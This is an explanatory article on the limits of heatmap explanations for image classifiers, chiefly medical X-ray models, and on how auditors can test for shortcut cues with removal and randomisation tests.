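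A new kind of intervention does help distinguish the explanations. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 rules out the other explanation. In larger networks, it is much harder to know which interventions will distinguish the candidates. For explanations in words, the rabbit edit is a partial version of this test, because it changes a specific claim and we then check whether the model writes something different.

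## What can an auditor conclude from a heatmap?

Auditors can use a heatmap to support three claims: that a model used a certain region of a picture, that it did not use another region, and that it relies on an improper cue in many pictures. Each claim needs different evidence, and a heatmap alone establishes none of them. Treating it as proof is a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim about it, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists separately from statistical errors.

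### Three claims

An auditor can use a heatmap to choose which region of a picture to test. To check whether the model used that region, the auditor can change it and run the model again. If the class score moves much more than it does after similar changes elsewhere, the region mattered for that one picture.

Showing that a model did not use a region is harder, because a cool area can have several causes. Grad-CAM's ReLU hides evidence against the class, HiResCAM leaves blank some areas that can affect the output, and a refinement step can remove heat. Covering the region and finding no change isn't proof either, since another part of the picture may carry the same evidence. The claim is proven only if the network is built so that the region cannot affect its output. Otherwise, the auditor can make only the weaker claim that a specified set of changes had no effect.

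To claim that a model relies on an improper cue, an auditor has to test many pictures and show that adding or removing the cue changes the output in a substantial share of them. Someone who knows the subject also has to explain why the cue is improper. Ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test pictures often contain the same misleading correlations as the training pictures, so a model that exploits them still scores well.

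Added structure can hide a shortcut from an auditor or suggest one the model didn't use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts in medical images. Suppose one hot cell in a coarse heatmap covers both the edge of a collapsed lung and part of the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. The coarse map could be the same whether the classifier used the lung or the drain. If the refinement then follows the edge of the lung, the auditor could miss that the classifier used the drain, and if it follows the drain, the auditor could suspect a shortcut when the classifier used the lung.

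Some refinement methods are designed to favour heatmaps that match what people expect. *SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) refines heatmaps for a network that detects bacteria against a background of electronic circuits. It uses each highlighted point, together with the detector's predicted box, to prompt the segmentation network SAM 3 for an outline, then keeps only the points whose outlines fit the annotated box well enough and contrast with their surroundings. The refined maps are much tidier, and Tan and colleagues count the removal of heat from the corners of the boxes as a success. But if the detector had responded to part of a circuit in one of those corners, this filter would delete the evidence. They judge the refined maps by how they look, and matching an expert's expectations is a poor test for a tool meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

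### Faults that heatmaps revealed

Heatmaps have revealed real faults in models. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a heatmap from a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The map highlighted the heart, but it also had high values on the word "PORTABLE" and on the letter L at the side of the film. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the "PORTABLE" label predicts disease, though it gives a doctor no information about the heart.

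A heatmap suited this case well because the labels were far enough from the heart for even a coarse map to separate the two, and anyone could see that the labels were irrelevant. Similarly, with the doctor and nurse classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues examined, heat on faces and hair prompted a useful check of the training data.

*RoentMod* (2025) notes that heatmaps have exposed visible shortcuts, but that experts have to review large sets of maps to find them. Other shortcuts have no visible shape. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites earlier work by the same researchers, in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploited signs of sex and race that people couldn't see in the brain scans.

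### Finding a fault nobody mentioned

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced faults into networks and studied whether heatmaps helped people notice them. For one fault, they put every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could sort empty backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, and most of the 15 attribution methods they tested strongly highlighted the background. Zhou and colleagues later showed that a network could also succeed on this dataset using the animals alone.

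In a separate study with dog breeds, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3.

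The first two kinds of map may therefore have helped, and most participants said the heat was not where they expected it. But some still recommended the faulty model. Participants rejected models with other faults, such as mislabelled training data, more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may behave differently in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

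A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), removed the hint that something might be wrong. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a planted cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of those pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

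The table gives the structural similarity of the heatmaps for hand X-rays with the hospital tag, where 1 means identical:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged film, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged film, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged film | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

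The maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. An auditor who saw only one network's map would have to distinguish 0.65 from 0.56 by eye. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best for the faulty network, but it also came closest to a false alarm for the normal one, as expected of a method that tends to copy edges.

For films without the tag (last row), guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks, so it gave no warning. The gradient maps differed, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't there, and noise alone can make two gradient maps differ. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

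Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate models. They told only some of them that the models might rely on improper cues. Whether or not participants had been warned, their median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with a SmoothGrad heatmap, which was still too high to stop the model's release. Only people who had the warning and used TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

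*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Both could be right, because a statistical comparison may pick up differences between explanations that people don't notice when they look at a few. That would support automated screening, but not inspection by eye.

### Heat in the expected place

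Heat on the right organ may not be enough reason to trust a model, nor heat elsewhere enough reason to suspect it. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, however, treats a large share of heat outside the brain as a sign of overfitting or inconsistent features.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption with chest X-rays. In one task, a network had to recognise pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. During training, 90 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from one view. In the test, most came from the other, so a network that had learned to recognise the view would do badly.

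The researchers then tried to make networks ignore everything outside the areas that experts had marked. ActDiff penalises a network if its internal response changes when the pixels outside those areas are shuffled. GradMask penalises gradients outside them. The AUC in the table is the probability that the network ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

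| Training | AUC | Overlap of gradient map with marked areas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |

ActDiff made the network much better at the task without improving its map. GradMask gave the best-looking map of the three, but the network did no better than guessing.

The relationship was stronger in an artificial task where the misleading cue was a separate shape in the corner. There, better maps went with better performance. The same two methods also improved both measures in a task about enlarged hearts. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large differences between training and test data, but their explanation for the mismatch is plausible. They suggest that a network can also use a misleading cue inside the marked area. A different view or scanner changes the contrast of the lungs as well as the shoulders,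 so a network can use the lungs and still be recognising the scanner.

Heat on the lungs therefore can't clear a model. Heat elsewhere is only a reason to investigate.

### Tests on medical images

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) reports four tests of eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with collapsed lungs or pneumonia. No method passed all four. XRAI is the most relevant to added structure because it takes its outlines from a segmentation of the picture. It located both conditions better than the other seven methods, but its maps changed too little when the researchers fully randomised the network. An auditor who chose a method by its localisation score would therefore have picked one that failed the randomisation test.

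Even XRAI's localisation was modest. On a scale where 1 means a map marks all the affected pixels and no others, it scored 0.224 for collapsed lungs, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline them. Using the same picture for every patient, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, scored 0.142 and did at least as well as most of the methods.

Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test here, although it had failed with X-rays of children's hands in the original sanity checks. This may be because a method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. Chest X-rays all have much the same layout, so their maps are probably similar, which would make the test easy to pass.

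Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the heatmaps. For collapsed lungs, the similarity was 0.176 for SmoothGrad and 0.643 for XRAI. The two networks may have used somewhat different features, but a SmoothGrad map that changes this much after retraining is weak evidence about a product whose maker retrains it regularly. Because retraining alone changes the maps this much, an auditor can also learn little about SmoothGrad from a large change under randomisation.

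Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a later analysis led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, which tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate on chest X-rays, but its heatmaps overlapped with radiologists' outlines 24 per cent less, on average, than a second group of radiologists' outlines did. The gap was widest for small abnormalities and complicated shapes, which a coarse grid captures least well.

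*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a similar, more recent result. A radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. Neither study establishes whether the maps were wrong or the network really used something else, so both provide limited evidence about faithfulness. In either case, a doctor who takes the highlighted area for the lesion would be misled.

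### Sharpness and trust

Doctors often like heatmaps, but their ratings measure only how plausible the maps look. In *HybridCATNet*, a study of pneumonia detection, clinicians gave Grad-CAM maps an average of 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, even though the method tends to redraw the input image.

Heatmaps may also help doctors with their own work. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* cites a tuberculosis study in which ten of 13 physicians (77 per cent) were more accurate with visual explanations. But a map that points at the diseased area could help a physician even if the model had not used that area.

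These studies don't isolate the effect of sharpness. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* came closer with a blind comparison of Grad-CAM and a method intended to give finer maps. Five neuroradiologists scored 2,500 slices, but they rated the quality of the maps, not their trust in the network. A direct experiment would show doctors the same coarse maps with and without refinement, for sound and faulty networks, and count how often they accepted a faulty network.

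### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that affect them. In 2024, US, Canadian and British regulators published joint transparency principles for medical devices, under which manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic.

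The US standards agency NIST comes closest to addressing faithfulness. One of its voluntary *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. None of these texts specifies a test for heatmaps, so the manufacturer or the auditor chooses one.

### A pacemaker in a chest film

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 0.82 probability of heart failure, and the refined heatmap sharply outlines a pacemaker. Pacemakers are common among heart patients, so the classifier could have learned to treat them as a sign of heart failure. It might then miss heart failure in patients without a pacemaker.

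The auditor should look at the coarse map first. If the film is 40 centimetres wide and the pacemaker is 4.5, the pacemaker is about 25 pixels across in a 224-pixel picture. It fills 0.6 of a cell in a 7 by 7 map, so the map can't show its outline. A hot cell over the pacemaker could mean that the model relied on the pacemaker, the collarbone, or something further away in the receptive field.

If a heatmap is cool over a device, an auditor can't conclude that the network ignored the device. In the analysis of seven methods, a network was nearly perfect at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes (AUC 0.97), but Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases.

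For the guide swap, the auditor paints the pacemaker out of a copy of the film and gives that copy only to the upsampler. If the outline disappears, it came from the guide. The auditor then restores the original guide, randomises the classifier's weights and repeats the whole procedure. Even random filters respond strongly to a bright metal object, so the outline may well remain.

Only the removal test measures reliance. Here, the classifier itself receives the film with the pacemaker and its wires painted out. Suppose the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.41, while painting over an equally large area on the other side of the chest lowers it only to 0.80. The auditor should repeat the edit with different fillings. The table lists what each result allows the auditor to write:

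| Test | Result | Permitted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse map | Hot over the device | The unrefined map highlights a block that contains the pacemaker. |
| Coarse map | Cool over the device | The unrefined map does not highlight the pacemaker. |
| Guide swap | Outline disappears | The outline came from the guide. |
| Random weights | Outline remains | The outline is not evidence of what the classifier learned. |
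| Random weights | Outline disappears | The displayed map depends on the classifier's weights. |
| Removal | 0.82 falls to 0.41, control edit gives 0.80 | The classifier's output for this film depended on the pacemaker. |
| Removal | No change | Removing the pacemaker did not change the output for this film. |

If the outline disappears in the guide swap but removing the pacemaker from the image still lowers the probability, the refinement step drew the outline and the classifier did use the device. The removal test is the evidence for that finding, and the heatmap only suggested what to test. If removal has no effect, the auditor still can't conclude that the classifier ignores pacemakers, because an enlarged heart in the same film may have been enough evidence on its own.

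To make a claim about many patients, the auditor could take 200 films that show no pacemaker and that the classifier called negative, and add a pacemaker to each. If the classifier then called 30 of them positive, the rate would be 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to confirm their planted faults. Their threshold for calling a network faulty was 85 per cent, but it was meant for sorting experimental networks, and a hospital may reasonably find 15 per cent unacceptable.

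Better tools for such edits are appearing. *RoentMod* uses an image generator to modify chest X-rays. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hides parts of medical images, measures the effect on classifiers, and compares the results with a radiology resident's readings of masked X-rays.

Auditors can also search for recurring cues by grouping the heatmaps of many pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that an earlier grouping method assumes a cue contributes in the same place in every picture. If an upsampler refines the heatmaps first and outlines every pacemaker, hundreds of maps will share that shape and may form a convincing group, even if the classifier ignores the device. Grouping the coarse maps would be safer.

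### What an audit report should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, because a map has a definite meaning only under the assumptions that produced it. They cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An auditor who tries several methods and prints only the most convincing map is therefore likely leaving out maps that disagree with it. The choice of layer also matters, and *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) usefully shows Grad-CAM maps from the final layer alongside averages over all layers.

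For a refined heatmap, the report should state:

- **Method:** the attribution formula, any baseline, the class it explains, and the other methods the auditor tried.
- **Layer and grid size:** for example, the last convolutional layer at 7 by 7, with the unrefined map printed next to the refined one.
- **Refinement:** the upsampling method and its settings, including any second network that helped to place the edges.
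- **Guide:** the picture that the refinement step consulted, and any changes made to it.
- **Display:** the colour scale, any threshold, and the size of the scores before rescaling.
- **Tests and results:** every guide swap, randomisation and removal test, with the number of pictures, the control edits and the results, including those that were inconclusive.
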